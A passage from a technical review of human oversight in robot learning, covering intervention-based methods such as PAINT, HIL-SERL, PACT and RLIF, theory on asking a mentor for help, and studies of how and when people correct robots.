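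The number of examples was small because the danger was simple, and ρ was small because an untrained program kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the program had learned to avoid the zone and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program already trained to that level would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

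Some dangers also take a long time to reach. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning programs of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. The paper estimates that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

So a person has to oversee a careful robot for longer, because they have to wait for examples of danger. The paper proposes that the program seek out catastrophes early in training and call the person only when it approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar. More recent systems, such as *UniIntervene++* (2026), use software to decide when to intervene and keep the person as a backup.

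The method carries over to robots only in part. The researchers could slow the game down, which is impossible with a falling cup. They also chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is not one of these, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a robot that grips a cup badly may be bound to drop it long before anyone sees it slip.

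### Learning which mistakes the robot cannot undo

Most failures on a workbench are less serious than the ones a Blocker is meant to prevent, but they matter because somebody has to put things back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed a program called PAINT to reduce how often a person has to do this. They call a state irreversible if the robot cannot return from it to its starting situation by itself, so a peg on the floor counts even though a person can pick it up in seconds.

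PAINT trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states. While the robot practises, the classifier estimates the probability that the robot can still recover. When that estimate falls below 50%, the robot signals for a reset. A person resets the scene and labels some of the states the robot has just been through as reversible or irreversible. PAINT retrains the classifier on these labels.

The person needs to label very few states. Once the robot gets stuck, it stays stuck, so the program only has to find the step where that happened. In a recording of 1,000 steps, it first has the person label step 500. If the robot was already stuck by then, the person labels step 250 next, and otherwise step 750. About ten labels are enough for all 1,000 steps, and about 18 are enough for a recording of 200,000 steps.

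The labels also change what the robot tries to do. PAINT gives every action that leads to an irreversible state the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task, ε is an extra penalty and γ is the discount on future rewards. This is the total the robot would collect if it received a reward slightly worse than the worst one forever. With a lowest reward of 0, a penalty of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the value is −100. The robot therefore learns to stay away from such states, although it asks for help only after it judges that it has entered one.

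| Simulated task | What the robot cannot undo | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | Fixed, after every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it outside a boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

In the maze, methods that need a label for every step would have used 200,000 labels. On the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed around 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. The requests became rarer as training went on. On the running task, it needed about as many resets as a version that received a correct label at each of 3 million steps.

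Labelling would take about 68 minutes for the mug task and 139 minutes for the peg task if each label takes four seconds, which is only a guess based on how quickly people compare short clips. If each reset takes a minute, resetting would take about as long as labelling. But nobody would have to watch the robot in between, provided it recognises when it is stuck.

Xie and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation. A physical arm that takes ten actions per second would need 83 hours for 3 million steps. They also found that in the maze, PAINT learned much better if the robot moved at random after judging itself stuck, because this gave the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states. A physical arm that moves at random after something has gone wrong could break a part when it would otherwise have needed only a manual reset. The classifier can also be wrong about dangers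 that the robot first meets late in training, and the robot may then ask for help much too late.

### Can asking for help prevent the first disaster?

PAINT has to get stuck before it can learn to recognize being stuck. If the first mistake could be fatal, the robot needs another source of information. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies mathematically whether a person who answers questions can provide that information.

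In their model, a learner works for T steps. At each step it sees its situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who tells it what they would do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of getting through all T steps is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

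Ordinary learning theory aims to make the average loss per step approach zero, which is easier than avoiding catastrophe and does not guarantee it. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 0.004%.

The main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

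|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Under this assumption, using advice from a nearby situation can raise the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The learner therefore has a reason to ask for advice when nothing similar has come up before.

But it isn't sufficient by itself. The researchers prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner whose rate of asking approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. For example, suppose each situation is described by a single number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. If the robot asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the robot has to guess in those. With L at 1, a wrong guess carries an average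 risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the robot makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The second assumption rules this out by requiring the mentor's rule to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm has two parts. A standard learning method, which queries the mentor at random now and then, keeps the number of mistakes low. A distance check limits the harm from each mistake by triggering a query whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action the learner is about to take. The regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a query in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

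This first result concerns only whether the learner survives, not whether it gets any work done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to learners whose actions permanently change what happens next and who never get a reset. In the paper's example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner on its own cannot tell which is which. With a mentor, the paper's algorithm earns an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking for help goes to zero. The paper also improves the rate of asking to T^(−1/(2n+2)).

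### Where the theory fails for robots

Both rates depend heavily on n. The table shows how many times longer a robot must work to halve the guaranteed rate of asking, ignoring the slowly growing logarithmic terms.

| Dimensions (n) | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 7 | About 1.1 billion | 65,536 |

The positions of an arm's seven joints alone take seven dimensions to describe. Under the 2025 guarantee, an arm like this that had worked for an hour would need about seven and a half years to halve its rate of asking for help. Camera images have far more dimensions. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real robot might need much less help, but the theory does not show that it would. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could improve the result considerably.

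The learner must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The researchers compare this to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist. For a robot, the obvious measures of similarity can be badly wrong. Two camera images may look almost identical although the gripper touches the glass in one and stops a millimetre short in the other. The safe action may therefore change abruptly between situations that the measure rates as nearly the same. A better description of the situation would in principle place the two far apart, but it would have to be found first.

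The model also assumes that the robot can always wait for the mentor's answer and that it observes its situation completely, but a camera cannot show whether a screw is loose. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so a robot with a careless mentor may learn to be nearly as careless.

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor and give the learner the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. Acting can earn at most 1 point but can lose an unlimited amount. They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only if a situation is close enough to familiar ones and past results have not shown it to be harmful. Its average loss per step, compared with the best choices, approaches zero for any fixed mix of situations. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can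 guarantee this, because doing nothing is safe but teaches the learner nothing.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over.

### Is a prevented failure a lost lesson?

An overseer who prevents every mistake might also prevent a robot from learning, depending on what data the learning method uses. A policy that only copies a person's actions doesn't learn from the robot's failures, though it does need examples of recoveries. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) showed that a program can also learn to detect failures while the robot is running without any examples of failure in its training data. The program scores its uncertainty about what the robot is doing and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that varies over the course of the task.

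Methods that estimate the value of a situation need bad outcomes or a substitute for them. If a robot has always succeeded, its only evidence that one situation is worse than another is that some successes take longer. ThriftyDAgger, for example, occasionally let its robot run unaided so that it could learn to estimate risk.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested how a wheeled robot should use records of its collisions. They collected 200,000 time steps in simulation, a tenth of them from trials that ended in a collision. Their method uses the collisions only to estimate how good each situation is. The policy copies actions only from successful trials, with more weight on those that the estimate rates highly.

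| Training method | Success | Collisions | Collisions in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful trials | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, everything mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, collisions only for estimating value | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Mixing in the collisions indiscriminately made the robot slightly worse, and using them only to estimate value made it slightly better. But the gain over training on successes alone was 1.4 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. The best method drew only 1.5% of its value-training data from collisions, a much smaller share than in the full dataset, so part of its advantage over mixing may come from using fewer collisions rather than from keeping them out of policy training. The evidence suggests that failures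 are useful in small amounts.

A robot can often learn from a near-failure instead of a real one. In *Trial without Error*, the learner received a penalty for each blocked action, even though the catastrophe never happened. RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* describes, gives a negative reward when a takeover starts. But if someone always steps in when the gripper comes within ten centimetres of a glass, the robot will learn to keep ten centimetres away, even if two would be enough.

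People can also stage failures. Li and colleagues steered a robot arm by remote control into the kinds of failure it was likely to cause on its own. They recorded three kinds of motion: successes, failures and recoveries from near-failures. Each kind took 10 to 20 minutes to record and included 40 to 80 motions. A model trained on these recordings predicted failures a few steps ahead. The arm then practised by reinforcement learning. Before each action, the model added up the predicted probability of failure over the next few steps, and if the sum was too high, a separate recovery policy chose the action instead.

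The arm practised three tasks for 50 trials each: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving decoration, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. On average, it had 73.1% fewer failures that required intervention than an arm trained without the safeguard, and it performed 11.3% better. The difference in performance is less convincing than the reduction in failures, because the safeguarded arm already scored higher on all three tasks before practice began, and the other arm improved more on two of them.

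Staging failures does little damage because the objects need not be fragile. In the first task, the researchers only assumed that the object would break if it hit the wall. Staging the failures and recoveries takes a person about 20 to 40 minutes per task. Even if the unprotected arm had failed in all 50 trials, a 73% reduction would have avoided about 37 resets, or 37 minutes at a minute each. Over a session this short, staging therefore saves roughly as much time as it takes if failures need only a quick reset. It is clearly worthwhile once failures break things or practice goes on for longer.

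Staged failures cannot cover everything that might go wrong. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, failures fell by 43.6% on average, but the safeguarded robots still failed in roughly 900 to 3,400 trials over a million steps of practice. The staged examples came from adding random disturbances to the robot's starting policy, and a policy that keeps learning will eventually reach situations its starting policy never did.

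A simulator can produce more failures than a person has time to stage. In *Recova* (2026), a software agent builds a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, causes failures there and tests ways to recover from them. The researchers then refined the policies on four real robot workstations. Average success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% with further training on real trials and human demonstrations, and to 87.5% with the recovery skills. On one task, the human intervention rate fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds. Those rounds also included real trials, so the simulated failures replaced only some of the real ones.

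*WhatIf* (2026) helps a robot learn more from the failures that do happen. Its program infers the physical conditions of the failed attempt, such as the object's mass and friction, and then predicts how other actions would have turned out under the same conditions. A robot that breaks a glass while pushing it can therefore learn about many other pushes without trying them. If the program finds an action that would have worked better, it attributes the failure to the robot's choice and starts the next attempt from the better action. Otherwise, it doesn't count the failure against the choice.

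All of these substitutes depend on a model that predicts bad outcomes, but a common way of training such models averages bad outcomes with good ones. Suppose that in nine pushes out of ten a cup stops 20 centimetres from the edge of the table, and in the tenth it slides 5 centimetres past the edge and falls. A model trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average, 17.5 centimetres from the edge, where the cup looks safe. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner that is given only the average future cannot avoid an irreversible outcome. Even a model trained on many examples of falling cups has to predict the fall as a separate possibility.

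## How fast does a physical robot learn when a person corrects it?

The memory-card arm learned one of twelve skills that Luo and colleagues taught to physical robots with a system called HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). They published it in *Science Robotics* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint, and other teams were still using it as the standard to beat in 2026. The robots reached 100% success on all twelve skills, mostly within one to two and a half hours. A person has to be present for nearly all of that time, even once the robot no longer needs correcting.

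### From examples to practice

Most skills took the same preparation as the memory card, with about 1,200 labelled images for the success classifier and then 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, the policy sent ten commands a second. Each trial ended when the classifier detected success or the time limit was reached, which was 10 seconds for the memory card and 20 seconds for fitting a car dashboard.

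Liu, who studied HIL-SERL to automate the operator's part, lists when the operator has to step in. The arm may hover around one spot with ever smaller movements. It may steer steadily away from the target because the program wrongly estimates which actions are good. During normal exploration, it may also be about to hit something or get stuck against the object it is supposed to fit.

An arm that explores partly at random could easily break a circuit board. The arm's low-level controller acts like a spring, pulling the gripper towards the commanded position with a force that grows with the gripper's distance from it. Luo and colleagues capped that distance, and therefore the force, so a bad command makes the arm press gently in the wrong place. They report that training did not damage the computer parts, and the assembled computer started up.

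The program learns a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high values:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The discount γ was 0.97 for the memory card. The formula does not depend on who chose action a, so the program can learn from the person's steps, the robot's steps and old steps.

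The program draws half of each training batch from a separate buffer of human data. Corrections go into both this buffer and the record of practice, while the robot's own steps go only into the record. Luo and colleagues say that this made training more efficient. They didn't test it separately, but arithmetic suggests why it would help. Twenty demonstrations of the memory-card task contain at most 2,000 steps, and practice added 32,000. If the program drew from all these steps equally, demonstrations would make up at most 6% of a batch by the end. Drawing half from a separate buffer keeps the human share at 50%. Adding the robot's own steps to that buffer would lower that share.

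The human half of the data starts with flawless demonstrations, and corrections gradually add recoveries from the positions this particular robot gets into. Storing the corrections in the record of practice as well keeps that record complete.

### What an hour or two of practice achieved

The table shows eight of the twelve skills. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 tests of each. The "in motion" column shows the number of recorded steps converted to minutes at ten steps a second.

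| Task | Training | In motion | Resets | Copying policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 90 min | 53 min | Scripted | 29% |
| Cable into clip | 75 min | 47 min | By hand | 95% |
| Top panel of a shelf | 60 min | 30 min | Scripted | 35% |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 120 min | 60 min | By hand | 41% |
| Handing over an object, two arms | 150 min | 72 min | By hand | 79% |
| Timing belt, two arms | 360 min | 180 min | By hand | 2% |
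| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 75 min | 17 min | By hand | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 60 min | 42 min | Scripted | 46% |

The copying policies averaged 49.7% across the twelve skills, but the kind of human data they received varied by skill. For ten skills, including the memory card, the team used HG-DAgger with as many trials as HIL-SERL and about as many interventions. Those ten averaged 54%. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where stepping in mid-motion is impractical, the copying policies had only demonstrations, 50 for Jenga and 200 for the pan. HIL-SERL started with 30 for Jenga and 20 for the pan.

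HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the copying policies. Much of the difference comes from HIL-SERL's discount, which makes later success worth less, whereas copying alone doesn't reward a policy for being quicker than the person. On the memory-card task, each tenth of a second of delay reduces the value of success by 3%. At the start of a trial, success after 4.8 seconds (HIL-SERL's average) is therefore worth 0.23, and success after 8.3 seconds (the copying policy's average) is worth 0.08.

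A robot that succeeds in all 100 tests could still fail up to about 3% of the time. The tasks were also narrow. The memory-card arm started from positions within a range of a few centimetres and a few degrees, and Luo and colleagues did not test their policies in unstructured surroundings. The robots had to learn each new skill from scratch.

### Which ingredient did the work?

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the human input on three tasks. The comparison below also includes their copying policies, which learned from human data without trial and error.

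| Human input | Learning method | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations | Copying | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| 200 demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | Copying | 29% | 41% | Not tested |
| HIL-SERL's usual input | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without any human input, the robot never learned to succeed. Demonstrations alone were enough for the pan task, where one short motion decides the outcome. On the other tasks, the robot had 200 demonstrations, ten times as many as HIL-SERL normally uses, but it succeeded in only about half of the memory-card tests and none of the dashboard tests. At ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take 33 minutes to perform, so using them alone did not save human effort either.

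On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning from demonstrations did worse than simply imitating the demonstrations. The two arms must grasp a panel together, lift it, turn it and line up several pins, and the robot earns no reward to learn from unless it completes the whole sequence. Human corrections helped the arms complete it, which gave reinforcement learning the rewards it needed. Imitating the corrections did not work nearly as well, so the result depended on combining corrections with practice.

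The team did not test corrections without demonstrations, so the table cannot show whether the initial 20 are necessary. It also provides little information about corrections on the pan task, where they were impractical.

Three other methods that combined reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations also had low success rates on the dashboard, between 0% and 18%. One of them learns adjustments to a fixed copying policy, an approach that works badly when that policy is poor. *Res-HIL* (2026) has since added human corrections to this approach.

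### How much human time did the dashboard take?

The robot recorded 36,000 steps on the dashboard task, which is one hour of motion, but training took two hours. The other hour went on resets, deliberate pauses and computing. An operator who stayed throughout would have spent roughly the following:

| Part of the work | Human time |
|---|---|
| Examples for the classifier | 5 min |
| 20 demonstrations, up to 20 s each | Up to 7 min |
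| Watching or steering while the robot moved | 60 min |
| Resets, pauses and computing | 60 min |
| Total | About 2 h 12 min |

The total doesn't include setting up the cameras, resetting the scene between demonstrations, or running the 100 final tests. The tests would take at least another half hour if each reset took ten seconds.

The calculation so far assumes that only failed trials need a reset. Here successful trials need one too, because someone has to take the panel off again. Each trial could last at most 200 steps, so there were at least 180 trials. If every trial had taken 8.8 seconds, as the finished policy does, there would have been about 410. Resets may become more frequent as the robot improves, because its trials get shorter. If each reset takes ten seconds, 20-second trials allow 120 resets an hour, and 8.8-second trials allow about 190.

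The intervention rate captures very little of the operator's time. As an invented example, suppose the rate fell steadily from 40% to zero over an hour of robot motion. The operator would steer for 12 minutes and watch for the other 48. If the rate started at 20% instead, the operator would steer for 6 minutes and watch for 54, which still takes the full hour. The final stretch at zero takes as much of the operator's time as any other, because nobody knows beforehand that the next trial will need no help.

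In the Jenga task, an extreme case, the operator made no corrections during practice, so the intervention rate was zero from the first trial. But a person was still busy for most of the 75 minutes. Each trial lasted exactly two seconds, so the 10,000 steps made 500 trials. After each one, the person recorded whether the robot had succeeded and put the tower back in order. Each trial took about nine seconds in total, including the robot's motion.

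Two hours of training may still be worthwhile. If a person would otherwise steer the arms by hand for about 20 seconds per dashboard, the training would save time overall after roughly 400 dashboards, provided the finished robot could run unwatched.

### When a rescue teaches the wrong lesson

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot, because the program then credits the person's success to the robot's earlier mistakes and overestimates the value of those mistakes. They still used long interventions at the beginning, when the policy could do little alone, and shortened them as it improved.

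Suppose the memory-card arm drifts off course for ten steps, then the operator takes over and inserts the card in 20 more. With a discount of 0.97, the success is worth 0.54 at the takeover and 0.40 when the drift began. If the arm would almost never have recovered alone, both values should be close to zero. The formula for Q offers some protection because it uses the action the policy would take next, not the one the person took. But early in training, the data from that position include only the person's actions, and the program may give the robot's own action about the same value. The policy then moves towards actions with high values, which now include those that made the arm drift.

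A brief correction avoids most of this. The operator steers the arm back on course and lets go, and the robot then succeeds or fails on its own.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, address the problem in software with a method called PACT. They train a small model on the demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. When estimated progress drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as bad. It then compares the values the program gives to two actions at the takeover:

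gap = Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action)

The person has just rejected the robot's action, so it is a mistake if that action scores higher than the person's. PACT subtracts the whole gap between the two scores from the target value of the last step in the bad stretch, but only about 5% of it from that of the first, because it is less clear that earlier steps caused the problem. If the robot's action scores 0.6 and the person's 0.5, the last step's target falls by 0.1 and the first step's by 0.005. PACT also pushes the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

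On the stretches that PACT marked, HIL-SERL's value estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above the trials' discounted outcomes, and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below those outcomes. The outcomes include the person's rescue, so the correct values for a robot acting alone should be lower. The measurements therefore support the diagnosis that HIL-SERL overestimated the values, but they can't show whether PACT lowered them by the right amount.

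### Getting more from each correction

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. One task was to press a bell from above. The reward for ringing the bell is the same if the robot hits it sideways, which can tip it over, and a robot trained without the preferences tended to move sideways near the bell. The program pulls the robot's policy towards the person's action, strongly where that action still has a higher value than the robot's and more weakly once the robot's own action is as good. A separate rule keeps the pull weak in situations where nobody has intervened.

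This makes the method less dependent on perfect corrections. In one test, operators moved the arm away from danger but not back towards a good path. The method's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while the rate for a method that imitates corrections more directly fell from 66% to 30%.

*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selects which steps the policy learns from. It measures the policy's entropy, or how widely its choice of actions is spread. If entropy collapses early, the robot settles on one way of acting and stops exploring. The program estimates how strongly each step would change the entropy and leaves the top 10% and bottom 5% of each batch out of the policy update.

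Most of the discarded steps came from people. Discarding the same share at random did not help nearly as much. Human corrections affected entropy far more than the robot's own steps did, and some were redundant or lay outside the useful part of the workspace, so part of an operator's effort may contribute little to the policy or even hinder it.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human actions to set a minimum for the program's value estimates. It also limits the policy to actions near those a person might take, but lets it choose freely within that range. On a cable-routing task, success after about 70 minutes fell from 90% to 45% when the policy was also penalized for deviating from human-like actions within the range. Each version had only one training run.

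All four teams compared their methods with HIL-SERL on physical arms. The figures are averages across tasks.

| Method | Tasks | Success: HIL-SERL / new method | Intervention rate: HIL-SERL / new method | What the team held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 5 | 58% / 82.5% | 47.1% / 32.3% | 20 demonstrations, networks, data sampling |
| E2HiL | 6 | 66.7% / 84.2% | 59.4% / 50.0% | Robot, tasks, underlying learning method |
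| OHP-RL | 3 | 50% / 79% | Shown only as curves | Robot, tasks, form of reward |
| ReF-HIL | 5 | 5% / 96% | Shown only as curves | 20 demonstrations, starting positions, pretraining, update schedule |

None of the teams gave both methods a fixed amount of human correction. Operators intervene more when a robot does badly, so their effort depends partly on the method being tested. HIL-SERL also scored far below the 100% its developers reported, perhaps partly because it was trained for less time. The new methods probably use corrections better, but the size of their advantage depends on how well each team ran HIL-SERL.

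Deng and colleagues report 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions overall. These figures match an average over twelve comparisons, of which six are in the table, four are on a second robot and two are against another baseline. The 24.9% appears to mix relative gains with percentage points, because the paper describes the second robot's 45% gain in success as relative, while success on the six tasks in the table rose by 17.5 percentage points. The 9.3% is in percentage points, and even after this reduction, a person controlled the robot for half of all steps in the table's six tasks.

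When an operator has to stay for the whole run, a lower intervention rate saves them very little time, and shorter training saves more. PACT cut average training time per task from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes and raised the success rate. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, it reached 62.5% success after 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10% after 143. ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes of practice, not counting pretraining, to reach 90% success. The *E2HiL* comparison counts training in steps, so the time saved is uncertain.

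### Robots that drive and walk

Mobile robots can learn simple tasks from corrections even faster. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot without any reward, classifier or pretraining, and each training run took at most 15 minutes. The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using camera and depth images while avoiding obstacles and people. Both robots learned to follow a person from about four metres away.

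The program has no reward to learn from, so it learns its values from the takeovers. It trains Q towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot's overridden action. For all steps, including those where nobody intervened, it also uses the earlier formula with r set to zero, so each step takes on part of the value of what follows. Actions that usually lead to a takeover should therefore end up with low values. The program trains the policy to choose actions with high values and to copy the person's actions.

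The researchers compared this with a policy that copied about 2,000 steps of human driving. Their method also used 2,000 steps, but the robot chose some of the actions itself, so the copying policy had at least as many human actions to learn from.

| Test, 20 trials each | Copying | Learning from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
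| Corridor: avoiding a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot: sudden stop | 45% | 85% |

The copying policy often got stuck facing a wall, a position that a competent driver rarely gets into. The sharp turn was new to both policies, but only the one trained with interventions had practised recovering when it was losing sight of the person.

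Two thousand steps at five per second take just under seven minutes of supervision. Hardware delays and computing took up the rest of the 15 minutes, so the robot moved for only about half the session, as in the dashboard task. These robots controlled only forward speed and turning, whereas the dashboard policy controlled twelve directions of movement and the grippers. A driver can also correct a wrong turn at once without rebuilding anything. The session still needs more than one person, because someone has to walk in front of the robot.

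## How reliable are the corrections people give?

Many programs that learn from corrections, such as PACT, treat a takeover as proof that the robot was wrong, which helps only if the person was right. But people misjudge what a robot is about to do, react late and struggle with the controls. Several recent studies have measured how often they do.

### What learning methods assume about people

Learning from takeovers can involve assuming that people step in as soon as the robot takes a bad action and otherwise leave it alone. It can also involve assuming that the actions they take when they step in are close to the best possible.

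Copying methods such as HG-DAgger depend mainly on the quality of the corrections. The weighted copying in *Robot Learning on the Job* also depends on when people intervene, because it gives less weight to what the robot did just before they took over.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, did not assume that people's corrections are good. They argued that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows that something went wrong, but the car should learn to avoid such situations, not to brake late. RLIF gives the step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then uses reinforcement learning to make takeovers rare. With a person supervising, a physical robot arm took 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

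RLIF still needs well-timed interventions. In one simulated walking task, the supervisor was a program whose own walking scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert level. The robot learned to score 103 when the program stepped in at moments chosen by a good judge of walking, but scored 19 when it stepped in at random.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modelled the decision to step in:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(person's action) − Q(robot's expected action) − c)

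Q is the value of an action, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If the person's action is worth 3, the action they expect from the robot is worth 1 and c is 1, the probability that they take over is Φ(1), or 84%. If they expect the robot's action to be worth 3 too, the probability falls to 16%. The program also learns when the person doesn't step in, since they presumably think the robot is doing well enough.

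In a study with ten people, who intervened about 30–40% of the time, this model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network. But it accounts only for the current moment and assumes people know what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

| Method | Needs well-timed takeovers | Needs good corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Partly | Yes |
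| *Robot Learning on the Job* | Yes | Yes |
| RLIF | Yes | No |
| MILE | Yes | Yes, with some noise |

### People wait until progress stalls

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight people with experience steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 trials and 200,000 time steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the robot's and the people's actions.

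If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have scored worse at takeovers than at other times. They scored almost the same. The difference was in recent progress:

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

V is the value of a situation, which rises as the robot gets closer to success. V had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover, and progress, the change in V, was lower then than at other times for all eight people. The researchers used this pattern to predict a takeover whenever progress drops below a threshold. The best-fitting rule measured progress over nine steps and used a threshold of −0.158, so it responds to a clear fall in V rather than a pause.

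On data not used for fitting, the rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 11% for the other rule and 8% for random guessing. Stalled progress explains when people intervene better than single mistakes do, but most of the timing remains unexplained.

A larger dataset also suggests that people react to more than the current moment. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a physical robot arm put shapes into coloured holes. A model that used several features of the motion, such as direction and smoothness, predicted takeovers better than one that used only efficiency. Wang later used the same data to predict takeovers from the recent history of a learned value.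 Shuffling that history made the predictions worse for five of six models.

Many people intervened very late. Only 876 of the corrections, about a quarter, came in the first 90% of the planned motion and so qualified for Wang's analysis. Some of this delay is reasonable, because an arm heading for the wrong hole can look correct until it is almost there.

Robots learn different lessons from late takeovers than from early ones. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. In the paper's simulated tests, policies learned less from delayed takeovers than from prompt ones. The supervisor was sometimes late without being told to wait, either because they didn't react in time or because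 they held back to see whether the vehicle would recover. The paper proposes asking people afterwards roughly how late they were, then looking for the mistake in a longer stretch before the takeover.

RLIF penalizes the last step before a person takes over. Reinforcement learning passes some of that penalty back to earlier steps, but the program needs more trials to distinguish the original mistake from the harmless steps that followed.

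### A better robot gets stricter supervision

People's standards also depend on how well the robot has been doing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise a robot arm for 64 trials. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

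When the competent arm's motions were direct or made its goal obvious, people stepped in earlier than they did with the poor arm, with about 15% of the motion left rather than 4–5%. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's motions that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the poor arm's. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent arm and step in later. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

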